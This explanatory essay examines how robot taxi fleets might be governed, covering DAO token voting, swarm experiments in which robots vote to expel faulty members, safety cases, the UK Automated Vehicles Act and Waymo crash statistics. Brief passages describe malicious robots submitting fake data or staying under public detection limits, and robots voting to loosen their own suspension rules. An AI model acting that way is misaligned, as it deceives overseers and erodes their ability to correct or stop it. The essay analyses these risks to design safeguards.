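| Token-weighted voting | Each token carries one vote | Whoever buys the most tokens decides |
| Square-root voting | A wallet's votes equal the square root of its tokens | A holder gains votes by opening more wallets |
| Conviction voting | A vote gains weight the longer the holder keeps it on the same option | An urgent safety change takes too long |
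| Delegated voting | A holder passes votes to somebody else | A few delegates collect most of the votes |
| Optimistic governance | A proposal passes unless enough people object | A dangerous change passes because nobody was watching |

Square-root voting is meant to limit the influence of rich holders. Suppose one investor holds 1,000,000 tokens and 400 riders hold 2,500 each, also 1,000,000 in total. Under token-weighted voting, the two sides tie. Under the square-root rule, the investor has 1,000 votes and the riders have 50 each, or 20,000 together.

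But the investor can divide the tokens equally among 100 wallets. Each wallet then holds 10,000 tokens and has 100 votes, which gives the investor 10,000 votes instead of 1,000. With 1,600 wallets the total is 40,000, twice as many as the riders have. Splitting tokens equally among *n* wallets multiplies the votes by the square root of *n*, and a new wallet costs almost nothing. Unless the DAO can prove that each wallet belongs to a different person, the rule favours holders who cheat by splitting their tokens among the most wallets.

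A city could check wallets against its voter register, but then it could drop the tokens and give each resident one vote. Robots may be easier to identify than people. According to BlockEden.xyz's *OpenMind building the Android for robotics* (2025), a draft standard called ERC-7777 would give each robot a chip containing a secret key. A smart contract sends the robot a challenge, the robot signs it, and the contract checks the signature against a public record of the robot's maker, operator and serial number. This proves which robot signed the challenge, but not that the robot is safe.

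Conviction voting deals with a different problem, a sudden rush of new voters. At each step, a vote gains a fixed fraction of the weight it still lacks. If the fraction is 10% a day, a vote has 52% of its full weight after a week and 96% after 30 days. Somebody who buys a million tokens on the day of a decision therefore has little influence on it. The same delay would reduce the influence of members who had just learned of a dangerous fault.

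Under optimistic governance, the threshold for objections matters a great deal. If holders of 5% of the tokens must object to stop a software update, but only 4% of the tokens are usually voted, the update will pass even if every active voter objects. Ballandies and colleagues suggest optimistic governance for small decisions by AI systems, which people could override. It would suit a change of pick-up point in the example city, but any change that makes the taxis more dangerous should require active approval.

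### Fabric's promised constitution

The most ambitious plan comes from the Fabric Foundation, a non-profit linked to the robot software company OpenMind. Fabric's *The Infrastructure For The Robot Economy* warns that a few corporations may decide how robots behave, while the workers, consumers and communities most affected have little or no say. The foundation proposes "Constitutional Robotics", a set of principles and rules that it intends to store on a blockchain and connect to robots' identities and payments. It plans to bring interested groups together through partnerships, conferences and international discussions.

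Fabric says it is still building this layer. It says a broad set of stakeholders will shape the rules but does not explain how a community without tokens would vote on them.

The voting scheme uses Fabric's token, ROBO. According to the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, holders who lock up their tokens for a period receive voting weight, called veROBO, on proposals and network settings. Locking makes it harder to buy tokens for a vote and sell them soon after. Kraken calls the process "governance signaling", which suggests that the votes may be advisory.

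Fabric also plans to punish misconduct. An operator posts a bond in tokens before it registers a robot and offers services, and can lose some of it for breaking the network's rules. Other holders can show confidence in an operator by adding their tokens to its bond, and they then share any losses. Symbiotic, a blockchain company that works with OpenMind, describes a similar system that penalises robot operators for misbehaviour and depends on verification on the blockchain.

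The threat of losing money might discourage an operator from lying about its work. Whether it would discourage dangerous driving depends on the definition of misconduct, which the network's owner or coordinator sets, according to Symbiotic's description. The size of the bond matters too. A bond of $10,000 per taxi would be one hundredth of the $1 million of insurance in the Ohio bill. Losing it would not compensate an injured cyclist unless the rules sent the money to the cyclist.

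The token is already on sale. Coinone's *ROBO digital asset manual*, a disclosure by a South Korean exchange, links to token contracts on two blockchains but lists no network nodes and no security audit report. It also records no security incidents, but this is weak evidence of security because the project is so new. Bithumb's *패브릭 프로토콜(ROBO) 주요내용설명서(국문백서)* (2026), another exchange's translation of Fabric's white paper, describes a public ledger that coordinates computing, ownership and oversight for a general-purpose robot. Although the white paper mentions ownership, Kraken reports that the project says the units ROBO holders can buy to help bring new robots into service give them no ownership of the robots and no claim on their earnings.

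### A laboratory robot and a larger proposal

One robot has worked for an organisation run by smart contracts. *RODEO* (Groshev and Castelló Ferrer, 2026) describes how a wheeled robot with an arm spent three days in a university laboratory. When somebody found rubbish, the organisation created a task on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain and set aside 100 tokens as payment. The robot picked up the rubbish, took it to a bin that could identify it, and submitted a recording of its movements. An oracle replayed the recording in a simulator and released the payment if everything matched.

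The robot spent 200 tokens each time it charged its battery. It completed 51 rubbish tasks and charged eight times. The oracle typically took about one minute to check a rubbish task. The tokens had no value outside the experiment.

Nobody voted in the experiment. The contracts assigned tasks first come, first served, and Groshev and Castelló Ferrer left advanced governance to future work. Their experiment supports the narrower idea that a robot can leave a record its manufacturer can't later edit. Such a record would be useful after a taxi crash, but it is only as accurate as the data the robot sends, and Groshev and Castelló Ferrer acknowledge that a robot could submit fake or replayed data. The oracle also checked only whether the robot had done its job, using its stops, its arm movements, the gripper's release and the message from the bin. It didn't check how close the robot came to a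 person on the way.

Ballandies and colleagues propose a much larger system, which they call decentralized physical AI. Communities would own and govern every layer that a robot depends on, from electricity and sensors to computing, AI models and the robots themselves. They argue that one centrally controlled layer would bring back a single point of failure. In the example city, a DAO that owned the taxis but rented all its computing from one company could still lose the use of them if that company switched off the service.

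Parts of this plan exist. For instance, members of a network called onocoy install antennas that make satellite positioning more accurate, and earn tokens for the data. Yet no robot fleet runs on the full plan, and its most important safeguard is unfinished. Ballandies and colleagues write that people must be able to "pull the plug", but that it is still unclear how to guarantee this in practice. A fleet that can kill people should not be on the road until its designers have solved that problem.

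### Robots that vote each other out

In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which the voters were robots. New robots could join the swarm while it was working, and some might be broken or malicious. The swarm's task was to estimate how much of a floor was covered in white tiles, and the correct answer was 25%.

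Some of the faulty robots reported 0% every time. Others reported about nine percentage points less than the swarm's average, just inside the ten-point limit that an earlier system had used to detect outliers. Because the limit was public, a malicious robot could stay within it.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the public limit with a vote in three steps:

1. Robots check each other's recent estimates about every eight minutes. If at least half of the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, propose a removal, the contract opens a vote.
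2. Each eligible robot submits a list of the robots it suspects. The vote lasts for five blocks of the blockchain, or at least 75 seconds.
3. The contract removes every robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it.

The original robots could vote from the start, but a newcomer first had to contribute either one or ten valid estimates. The experiments mainly tested this waiting period, with ten simulated runs for each setting.

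In the first experiment, four of the 12 original robots were faulty. Each removal brought in three new robots, each with a 50% chance of being faulty. Requiring ten estimates led to fewer removals of honest robots. Subtle attackers still made up around a third of the swarm, but the swarm's estimate stayed within five percentage points of the correct answer.

In the second, much harsher experiment, all 12 original robots were honest and every newcomer was faulty. Two newcomers arrived after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more arrived whenever the swarm removed a robot. With the ten-estimate rule, the faulty share rose as high as 80%, then fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when the researchers stopped adding faulty robots. With the one-estimate rule, the faulty share reached 100% at some points and remained high, because the newcomers got their votes early enough to expel the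 honest robots. Only the original robots could add blocks to the blockchain, so expelling them could also freeze the voting system and prevent further removals.

In the third experiment, half of the newcomers were faulty on average. The ten-estimate rule eventually removed nearly all of the subtle attackers, and the swarm almost doubled in size. But the rule also expelled many honest robots, because the detection method treated three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, and honest robots naturally give similar estimates as they approach the correct answer.

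Zakir and colleagues also ran the second experiment with real robots, starting with eight in an arena of one square metre. The number of robots fell roughly as it had in the simulations, but the team did only one physical run for each of four settings. The results show that the procedure can run on physical machines, although four runs are too few to tell much about how often it would fail.

A vote like this would be too slow to stop a dangerous taxi. At 15 miles an hour, a taxi travels about two miles between checks and another third of a mile during the shortest possible vote. More fundamentally, the example city's 100 taxis run the same software, so a bad update could give them all the same fault. If one car failed to install the update, the other 99 might expel the only safe car. Voting among robots is better suited to finding a single car with a broken sensor.

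### Rules for people, operations for robots

The robots in these experiments could vote to expel each other, but they couldn't change the majority required, the length of the vote or the waiting period, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Zakir and colleagues describe this as operational governance without constitutional governance. For real swarms that include human stakeholders, they suggest people should control the constitutional part.

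Committees of people would vote on the conditions for removing a robot or pausing the swarm, the procedure for updating its software, and the kinds of action that need a human signature. Robots would then propose and vote on routine matters within those rules, such as isolating a faulty member. People could still pause the robots or demand a review, but under procedures they had set beforehand. One reason for this division is that a program that enforces its own rules can't detect when those rules are wrong.

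The division seems sensible, although Zakir and colleagues have not tested it. They also suggest that a stronger DAO could let robots vote on changes to their own rules, with a larger majority required for important changes. This is compatible with the division only if there are some rules the robots can never change. Otherwise the taxis could vote to raise the number of complaints needed to suspend them. If they all ran the same software, requiring 90 votes out of 100 would offer no more protection than requiring 51.

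Dividing the decisions this way also doesn't settle who sits on the committees. If the members are just the largest token holders, the humans controlling the robots will not be the people the robots might hit.

### Concentrated tokens and hostile takeovers

A few members can hold most of the voting power in a DAO with thousands of members. In 2022, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis studied ten large DAOs and found that in several of them, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. That figure is four years old and is based on wallets, which don't correspond exactly to people. But Groshev and Castelló Ferrer, citing later research, warn that simple token-weighted systems tend to centralise quickly.

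Ownership of Fabric's token, ROBO, looks likely to be concentrated at first. According to *Fabric Protocol*, an entry in the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki, 20% of the tokens go to the team and its advisers, 18% to the foundation's reserve, 5% to community giveaways and 0.5% to the public sale. If all of these tokens could vote with equal weight, the team, advisers and foundation would outvote giveaway recipients and public buyers by almost seven to one. The team and advisers get no tokens in the first year and receive them gradually after that, so their share of the votes may be smaller at first.

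Low turnout makes a large holding more powerful. If only 10% of tokens vote, a holder with slightly more than 5% can win alone. A team that held 20% of the tokens and voted together would win any vote with turnout below 40%.

Ballandies and colleagues report that turnout in DAOs is often low, and that a growing body of research suggests most users have little interest in governance. They offer a more hopeful comparison with Switzerland, where about 45% of voters take part in the average referendum but between 80% and 90% take part at least once in four years. If DAOs follow the same pattern, the people who vote may be more varied than turnout in a single vote suggests. But this would do little to prevent a takeover, because an attacker can wait until few people are voting.

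Attackers don't need to own the tokens for long. In a flash loan, somebody borrows a large sum, uses it and repays it within a single blockchain transaction. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the funds of Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project. The next day, the attacker used flash loans of about $1 billion to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to use an emergency rule that let the proposal take effect immediately. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, even though its contract counted the votes correctly and carried out the proposal as written.

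Locking tokens would have blocked this method, because the attacker could not have returned them in time to repay the loan. It would not stop a buyer who was willing to wait. Zakir and colleagues point out that attackers can also hide harmful code in a harmless-looking proposal. In a robot fleet, an update to the routes could also switch off a speed limit. A timelock helps only if somebody competent reads the code before the delay ends and has the power to block the proposal.

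### A pedestrian without tokens

Supporters have three good arguments for token voting. The first is transparency. A public ledger shows which wallets proposed a rule, which ones voted for it, and when it took effect. This is more than most companies reveal about their safety decisions. But wallets can be anonymous, so residents might see that one wallet cast 200,000 votes without learning that it belonged to the operator. A city can also require public, tamper-proof records without letting token holders decide.

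The second argument is that shared ownership gives people a reason to look after the fleet. Riders who hold tokens could share in the profits, and they would lose money if a terrible crash destroyed confidence in the taxis. However, this incentive is strongest for accidents that make the news.

Suppose the city's fleet has 1,000,000 tokens. The founders hold 400,000, outside investors 500,000, and regular riders have earned 100,000. They vote on the proposal to leave cyclists one metre of space. At the rates used earlier for the city's taxis, a one-metre gap saves 1,700 hours of journey time a year, but the taxis hit two cyclists a year instead of one. If an hour of taxi time is worth $30, the owners gain $51,000 a year. The extra injury would be hard to detect in the crash figures and is unlikely to affect the token price.

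Even if the proposal passes with 95% of the vote, the extra cyclist it will injure may never have had a vote. This can happen even when the procedure works perfectly, with every holder's identity proved, no single person dominating, and the result open for anyone to inspect.

Cyclists could buy tokens, but at $10 each, a majority would cost $5 million, or $125 for each of the 40,000 residents who walk or cycle along the busiest routes, and the price would rise as they bought. People at risk should not have to pay for a say in whether a machine may endanger them. The city could instead give every resident a free token that can't be sold, but voting with those tokens would amount to a referendum.

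The third argument is that no single company controls a DAO, so no executive can quietly weaken a safety rule. Members have the further protection of being able to leave. When a thief exploited a bug to drain The DAO in 2016, most of the Ethereum community switched to a version of the blockchain that returned the money. A minority kept the old record, now known as Ethereum Classic. Ballandies and colleagues regard this kind of split as a democratic check, since people who disagree can continue under their own rules. But pedestrians who share a street with robots can't split off in this way, and a collision can't be reversed as the theft was.

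The lack of a single controller can also be a disadvantage for people outside the network. *How do you trust a robot you've never met?* (Liphardt, 2025) asks readers to imagine a four-foot-tall robot coming up beside them as they walk through their neighbourhood. Liphardt runs OpenMind, so he has an interest in the answer, but the scenario is a good test. A pedestrian needs to know who is responsible for the robot and how to make it stop, and it does not help much to know that its rules passed with votes from thousands of anonymous wallets.

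These objections don't apply to every robot. If a DAO's members use a cleaning robot in a building that only they enter, the voters and the people at risk are nearly the same. Token voting becomes harder to justify as more outsiders come within the robot's reach.

### What token holders could decide in the example city

The example city could allow a DAO to own its taxis, as long as the token holders' votes could not weaken the city's safety rules. The holders could set fares, divide the profits and decide which new districts to apply for. They could also vote for stricter safety rules than the council requires, such as leaving cyclists two metres of space.

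To loosen a safety rule, the DAO would need the city's agreement as well as its own majority. The contract could enforce this by requiring a digital signature from the city, which would sign only after the council had approved the change. An approved change would then wait 14 days while an independent tester checked that the code did what the proposal described.

The fleet drives about 230,000 miles in 14 days. At the usual rate of one injury per million miles, the expected number of injuries during the delay is 0.23. That is acceptable when the taxis are running normally and the change is optional. If a faulty update had made them twenty times as dangerous, the expected number would be between four and five. The delay should therefore never apply to stopping the fleet or returning it to its last approved software version. Some DAOs elect a small emergency council for such cases, but the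 city's official on duty also needs a way to stop the taxis that works without the blockchain and that no vote can disable.

Finally, the city should issue the permit to a named company with an address and insurance, not to the DAO's smart contracts. An injured cyclist needs somebody to sue, even if the DAO settles disputes with juries of token holders, as some blockchain projects do. If the holders vote to dissolve the company, the permit ends the same day and the taxis stay in their depots.

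## Expert review before robots are allowed to operate

Before the example city gives the taxi company a permit to carry paying passengers, experts have to check whether the fleet meets the city's safety standard. Councillors can't find this out by riding in one of the taxis.

In a full review, a public body first sets the standard. The operator then writes a safety case arguing that the fleet meets that standard, and assessors who don't work for the operator examine it. The assessors answer questions the public body set in advance, and they publish their reasons. Finally, an official with legal power approves the fleet, approves it for fewer streets, or refuses it. The standard has to come first because otherwise the city will be tempted to choose one that the operator's evidence happens to meet.

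### What a safety case contains

A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough to test. The best-known standard for writing one about an autonomous vehicle is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It lists topics and hazards, and the developer generally has to deal with each one or justify leaving it out. The topics include the operating domain, machine learning, sensor and software failures, people inside and outside the vehicle, maintenance, and the reliability of the testing tools. The standard doesn't prescribe particular sensors or a number of test miles.

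The table shows what part of a safety case for the example city's taxis might look like. The large claim is that a taxi will not injure a child who crosses the road outside a school.

| Smaller claim | Operator's evidence | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi knows that it is near a school | Map records and camera tests | What happens if the map is out of date? |
| It detects a child stepping out between parked cars | Track tests with dummies, recordings from the road | How many tests used small dummies, rain or low sun? |
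| It can stop in time | Braking tests at 20 miles an hour on wet roads | Did the tests include worn tyres? |
| It stops safely if a camera fails | Deliberate faults on a track and in simulation | Which faults did nobody try? |
| All of this stays true after approval | Monthly counts of late braking near schools | Who sees the counts, and what number triggers action? |

The last row is an example of what UL 4600 calls a safety performance indicator, a measurement used to detect when part of the argument is no longer true. Suppose the operator claims that its taxis brake late near schools no more than once in 100,000 miles. Together the taxis drive 500,000 miles a month, so they should brake late at most about five times. If they do so 20 times in a month, the claim is almost certainly false, even if no child has been hurt.

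UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, but the assessor's job is to check whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The standard doesn't set an acceptable number of injuries. A company could therefore follow it and still aim for a level of safety that the city would reject.

A safety case can also turn into paperwork that nobody believes or reads. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had misjudged the danger that destroyed it. The firm acting as independent adviser had not checked the work properly. People who set out to show that a machine is safe will usually find some supporting evidence,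 so assessors should instead assume that the taxi will kill somebody and try to work out how.

### The British system

Britain divides decisions about self-driving vehicles between Parliament, ministers and officials. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" before the government can authorise it to drive with nobody monitoring the road. It passes if it was designed to travel autonomously and can do so "safely and legally" in particular places and circumstances. The Act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, and "safely" as to "an acceptably safe standard". Without the Act's other provisions, this definition of "safely" would leave the required level of safety almost entirely unspecified.

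Parliament therefore set a minimum standard by requiring the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with them than without them. A fleet could achieve the first aim but work against the second if, for example, it drew passengers off buses and put more cars on the road.

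The minister must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety when preparing the statement, but can choose which ones. The first statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament vote for it, and until then the minister can't authorise any vehicle. A later revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it. A future government could therefore change the principles without winning a vote, though it would need a new Act to lower the minimum safety standard.

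Once a statement is in force, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise each vehicle or type of vehicle, and officials do most of the assessment. Every authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself. A company must also be responsible for the vehicle, and the government should require that company to be competent, financially sound and of good repute. A public register lists the authorisations and the responsible companies.

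Under the Act, the minister chooses between a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and a higher one. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose review led to the Act, had consulted on three possible standards. Everyone who replied agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The government chose "equivalent" in its draft statement of June 2026, published in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard, and that asking for more would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. The first reason is technical. The other two involve weighing trade and delay against safety, and a minister who answers to Parliament is the right person to make that judgement.

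Most of the draft's ten principles describe good driving. For instance, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond to the emergency services. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users. The department considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because British trials are too small to produce enough data, police crash records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise.

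The department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. This inference is reasonable for people, since someone who steers smoothly and checks for cyclists can probably also recognise a mattress in the road. A machine may do the first two perfectly and still miss the mattress, so a test of good driving needs support from crash data. The Act requires some of this after approval, when the minister must monitor the vehicles and publish a report every year.

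techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, an industry association's response, supports both the standard and the focus on behaviour. Lawyers at the firm Stewarts are less satisfied. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that a duty to be "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists appears weaker than the standard for careful drivers.

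The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In October the department was analysing the responses, and both Houses still had to approve the final statement. techUK expected a consultation on the remaining rules around the turn of the year. The government hopes to have the whole system working by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). In August, the official online text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marked the section on the safety principles as not yet in force.

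Britain therefore has no authorised automated vehicles. Since 3 September, Londoners have been able to use Uber to book cars driven by software from the British company Wayve, but a licensed safety driver sits behind the wheel, as Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains. Marketing a vehicle as "self-driving" without an authorisation will be an offence from 7 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). More than three years will have passed between the Act and the full system, which is slow, but supervised trials can continue in the meantime.

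### How many miles would prove that a fleet is safe

Reviewers would most like to know how often the taxis will kill people, but a small fleet can't tell them. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and its true death rate is *r* per mile. The probability of getting that far without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

When *rn* is 3, this probability is about 5%. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of at least one death would be more than 95%. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the death rate.

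Federal estimates put the death rate on American roads at about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024. A fleet has to drive 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to that level. The example city's taxis drive 6 million miles a year, so they would need nearly 42 years. If human drivers improved to one death per 100 million miles, the taxis would need 50 years.

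Many safe fleets would also fail this test. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over 250 million miles, with only a 22% chance of zero deaths. After a single death, the fleet would need about 395 million miles in total to pass, which would take 66 years. By then the operator would have replaced the software many times, and the early miles would be weak evidence about the cars on the road.

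### What reviewers can use instead

Less severe crashes happen more often, so the city can use them to compare taxis with human drivers sooner. At the example city's rate of one injury per million miles, human drivers would injure 12 people over the distance the taxis cover in two years. If the taxis injure six, the 95% upper bound on their expected number of injuries is 11.8, just below 12. The same comparison using deaths would take 42 years. But injuries may be a poor guide to deaths, because a taxi could avoid nearly all the minor crashes that people have in slow traffic and still misread a rare situation at high speed.

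Data from two years of local driving would only be available after approval, so reviewers also rely on simulation. Engineers can simulate thousands of versions of a child stepping into the road without endangering anyone. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, so reviewers have to test it against reality. They could, for example, choose 100 track tests that the designers have never seen and ask the designers to predict each result using the simulation. If the predicted stopping distances were nearly always right, the reviewers could trust the simulation on braking, but they still wouldn't know whether its pedestrians behave like real ones.

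Pooling data from many places solves much of the problem of small samples. Forty-two fleets the size of the example city's could drive 250 million miles in a year. But pooled miles are useful only if the cars are alike and the roads are comparable, and a dry, wide street in Phoenix is very different from an icy hill. Under one of the draft British principles, comparisons with human drivers should likewise use data from similar places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

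### Waymo's crash record

Waymo offers the best evidence so far because it publishes how far its driverless cars travel, which most of its competitors don't. The company's own researchers have published several comparisons with human drivers. The Department for Transport cites their peer-reviewed results, along with research on insurance claims that also used Waymo's data.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, is the main independent study. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Companies had to tell the federal government about tiny scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They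 counted 64 crashes that met this test among Waymo's cars operating without a human driver.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own research | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Human drivers in Waymo's cities | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries; 92% fewer that injured pedestrians; 82% fewer that injured cyclists |
| Insurance claims, using Waymo's data | 25.3 million | Insured drivers in general | 88% fewer claims for property damage; 92% fewer for injuries |
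| Teoh and colleagues (IIHS) | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes; 81% fewer with injuries |

Waymo's rate in the IIHS study was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The method depends on the researchers' judgement, but they were cautious. They included 39 doubtful cases among Waymo's 64 crashes, and leaving these out would have cut its rate to about 0.5. Studies using other methods also found that Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

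The overall figure combines cities with very different results. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that result is based on just two crashes.

The data on cyclists are also too sparse to be reassuring. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. This neither confirms nor contradicts Waymo's figure of 82% fewer, which covers a different set of crashes. A council that worries mainly about cyclists should pay more attention to this lack of data than to the 68%.

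The study also did not settle how the fleet's risk of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. No fatal crashes were reported during the 50 million miles. Human drivers on similar streets were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have 1.1 on average over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time.

The study is only partly independent. Waymo supplied the mileage data, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions and blacked out parts of nearly all of them. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, but the researchers couldn't check because they had no mileage figures by speed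 limit.

The comparison group also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in these cities, but they don't show that the cars are as safe as a careful and competent driver, as British law requires. They also aren't evidence about another company's cars. If a newcomer applied to run the example city's fleet, Waymo's record would show only that driverless taxis can be fairly safe.

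A low crash rate can also hide a specific defect, such as the failure to stop for school buses in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, is looking into a crash in which a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old in a school zone. Reviewers therefore need to study individual failures as well as averages.

### Can experts decide what is safe enough?

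Some social scientists who study self-driving cars argue that whether a car is "safe enough" isn't a purely technical question, because the answer also depends on what the car is for and who bears the risk. A city might accept a risk from a driverless ambulance that it would refuse from a car delivering burgers, even if the measured risk were the same. Crash totals also don't show why a vehicle failed, and residents may reasonably be angrier about an injury that happened because a company skipped a test than about one nobody could have foreseen. On this view, the public has a legitimate interest in how engineers design and test the cars, as well as in how often they crash.

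The usual reply is that people without training misread risk, especially when it is new and outside their control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. The Department for Transport workshops also offer some support. Participants generally knew little about real collision rates and often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash they were discussing. A regulator who strictly applied that assumption would ban a fleet over a crash that no driver could have prevented.

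Because people can misjudge how often crashes happen, statisticians should do the counting, but the council should decide how much proof to demand. The 95% confidence level in the mileage calculation determines how often the city will turn away a safe fleet in order to keep out a dangerous one. Lowering it to 80% would reduce the requirement from 250 million miles without a death to about 134 million. The statisticians should explain what each choice would mean before the council decides.

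### How expert review fails

Reviewers may depend too much on the company's own data. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to federal regulators. A review shows this weakness when all its figures come from the operator and the reviewers have run no tests themselves. The British Act gives the government some protection by letting it demand information from the responsible company and require the company to name an individual who answers for that information.

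Conflicts of interest are harder to see. The US aviation regulator had left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Among robot reviewers, the warning signs are assessors who hope for future work from the operator, fees that depend on approval, and a panel that has never refused anyone. A long record of unconditional approvals should make a council suspicious, though a single refusal doesn't prove that a panel is independent.

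The third failure, asking reviewers too narrow a question, can happen even when they are honest and have all the data. If the city asks them only about collisions, they may approve a fleet that blocks ambulances or that hackers could take over. The sign is a conclusion broader than the question, such as an operator's announcement that experts have found its cars "safe" when they examined only the crash rate. The draft British principles don't cover cyber resilience, because the department plans to deal with it elsewhere. techUK supports this choice but wants the department to publish a guide showing where the rules address each major public concern. Outsiders could use the guide to check that the separate reviews hadn't missed a question.

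### A review panel for the example city

The city appoints a panel of seven. Five are experts: a vehicle safety engineer, a statistician, a machine learning specialist, a computer security specialist and a senior fire officer. The other two are residents who already know the subject from serving on the mini-public. No member may have earned money from the operator or one of its competitors in the past three years, or may do so for two years afterwards. This rule will exclude some of the best-informed engineers, but the panel can still question them as witnesses, with their interests on record.

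The operator pays the city $250,000 for the review before anyone knows who will be on the panel, and gets no refund if approval is denied. The fee works out to about four cents for each mile the fleet drives in its first year. A smaller city might share a panel with its neighbours, since few places have five such experts available.

The council has chosen a limit of three injuries a year and a confidence level of 95%. It asks the panel six questions:

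1. Does the evidence show that the fleet will meet the injury limit?
2. Are cyclists and pedestrians at less risk from the taxis than from human drivers?
3. Does the evidence come from the same software, and from similar streets and weather?
4. Can a taxi stop safely when a part fails, and move out of the way of emergency crews?
5. How hard would it be for an outsider to take control of the cars?
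6. What would show that any of these answers had become wrong?

The two residents help most at the beginning and end of the review. At the beginning, they add situations that the experts may have missed, such as the market that spills into the road every Saturday. In the British workshops, people in rural areas talked about speed and poor visibility, while those in towns focused on pedestrians. Residents of different districts would therefore probably suggest different tests. When the panel drafts its report, the residents can reject any passage they can't understand, but they don't vote on whether a statistical method is sound. Lay members may defer to the experts, which is one reason to appoint two and to let them write their own comments.

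Suppose the operator has driven 50 million miles in other cities with the same software and injured 15 people. The 95% upper bound is 23 injuries, or 2.8 a year for the example city's fleet, which is just within the limit. Five of the 15 were cyclists. If human drivers would have injured seven or eight cyclists over the same distance, the taxis seem safer for cyclists, but the upper bound for cyclist injuries is between ten and eleven, so the panel can't rule out that the taxis are more dangerous. The operator has also done almost no driving in snow.

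The panel therefore answers yes to the first question, "not shown" to the second, and yes except in snow to the third. The engineer and the fire officer then run their own tests on a borrowed taxi, which passes them. In one test, a firefighter waves the taxi away from a hose. The panel publishes its calculations, test results and any dissent. The operator may keep trade secrets out of the report, but the panel must describe what it has left out and why.

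The official who issues permits now has four main choices: approve the fleet, refuse it, ask for more evidence, or approve it only where the panel found the evidence good enough. The sensible decision here is to let the taxis operate in snow-free weather and keep them off the busiest cycling routes. If the official ignores the panel's doubts about cyclists, he or she must publish the reasons before the taxis carry passengers.

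## Granting limited powers and taking them back

After the official in the example city approves the taxis with restrictions, the operator needs a mandate, a document that states what the operator may do, for how long, and who can end the arrangement early.

### The parts of a mandate

A mandate for a robot fleet has seven parts. The scope names the company, the vehicles, the software and the service. The operating domain lists the streets, hours, speeds and weather. A fleet cap limits the number of vehicles, and a duration sets when the permission ends. Reporting duties specify what the operator must tell the city and how soon. Conditions for expansion set the test the fleet must pass before it can grow. The last part specifies who can suspend or revoke the permission, and on what grounds.

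Reviewers set some limits to address a known danger, such as snow. A cap on fleet size and a speed limit also reduce the harm from faults that nobody has found yet, so they are worth having even when every test has gone well.

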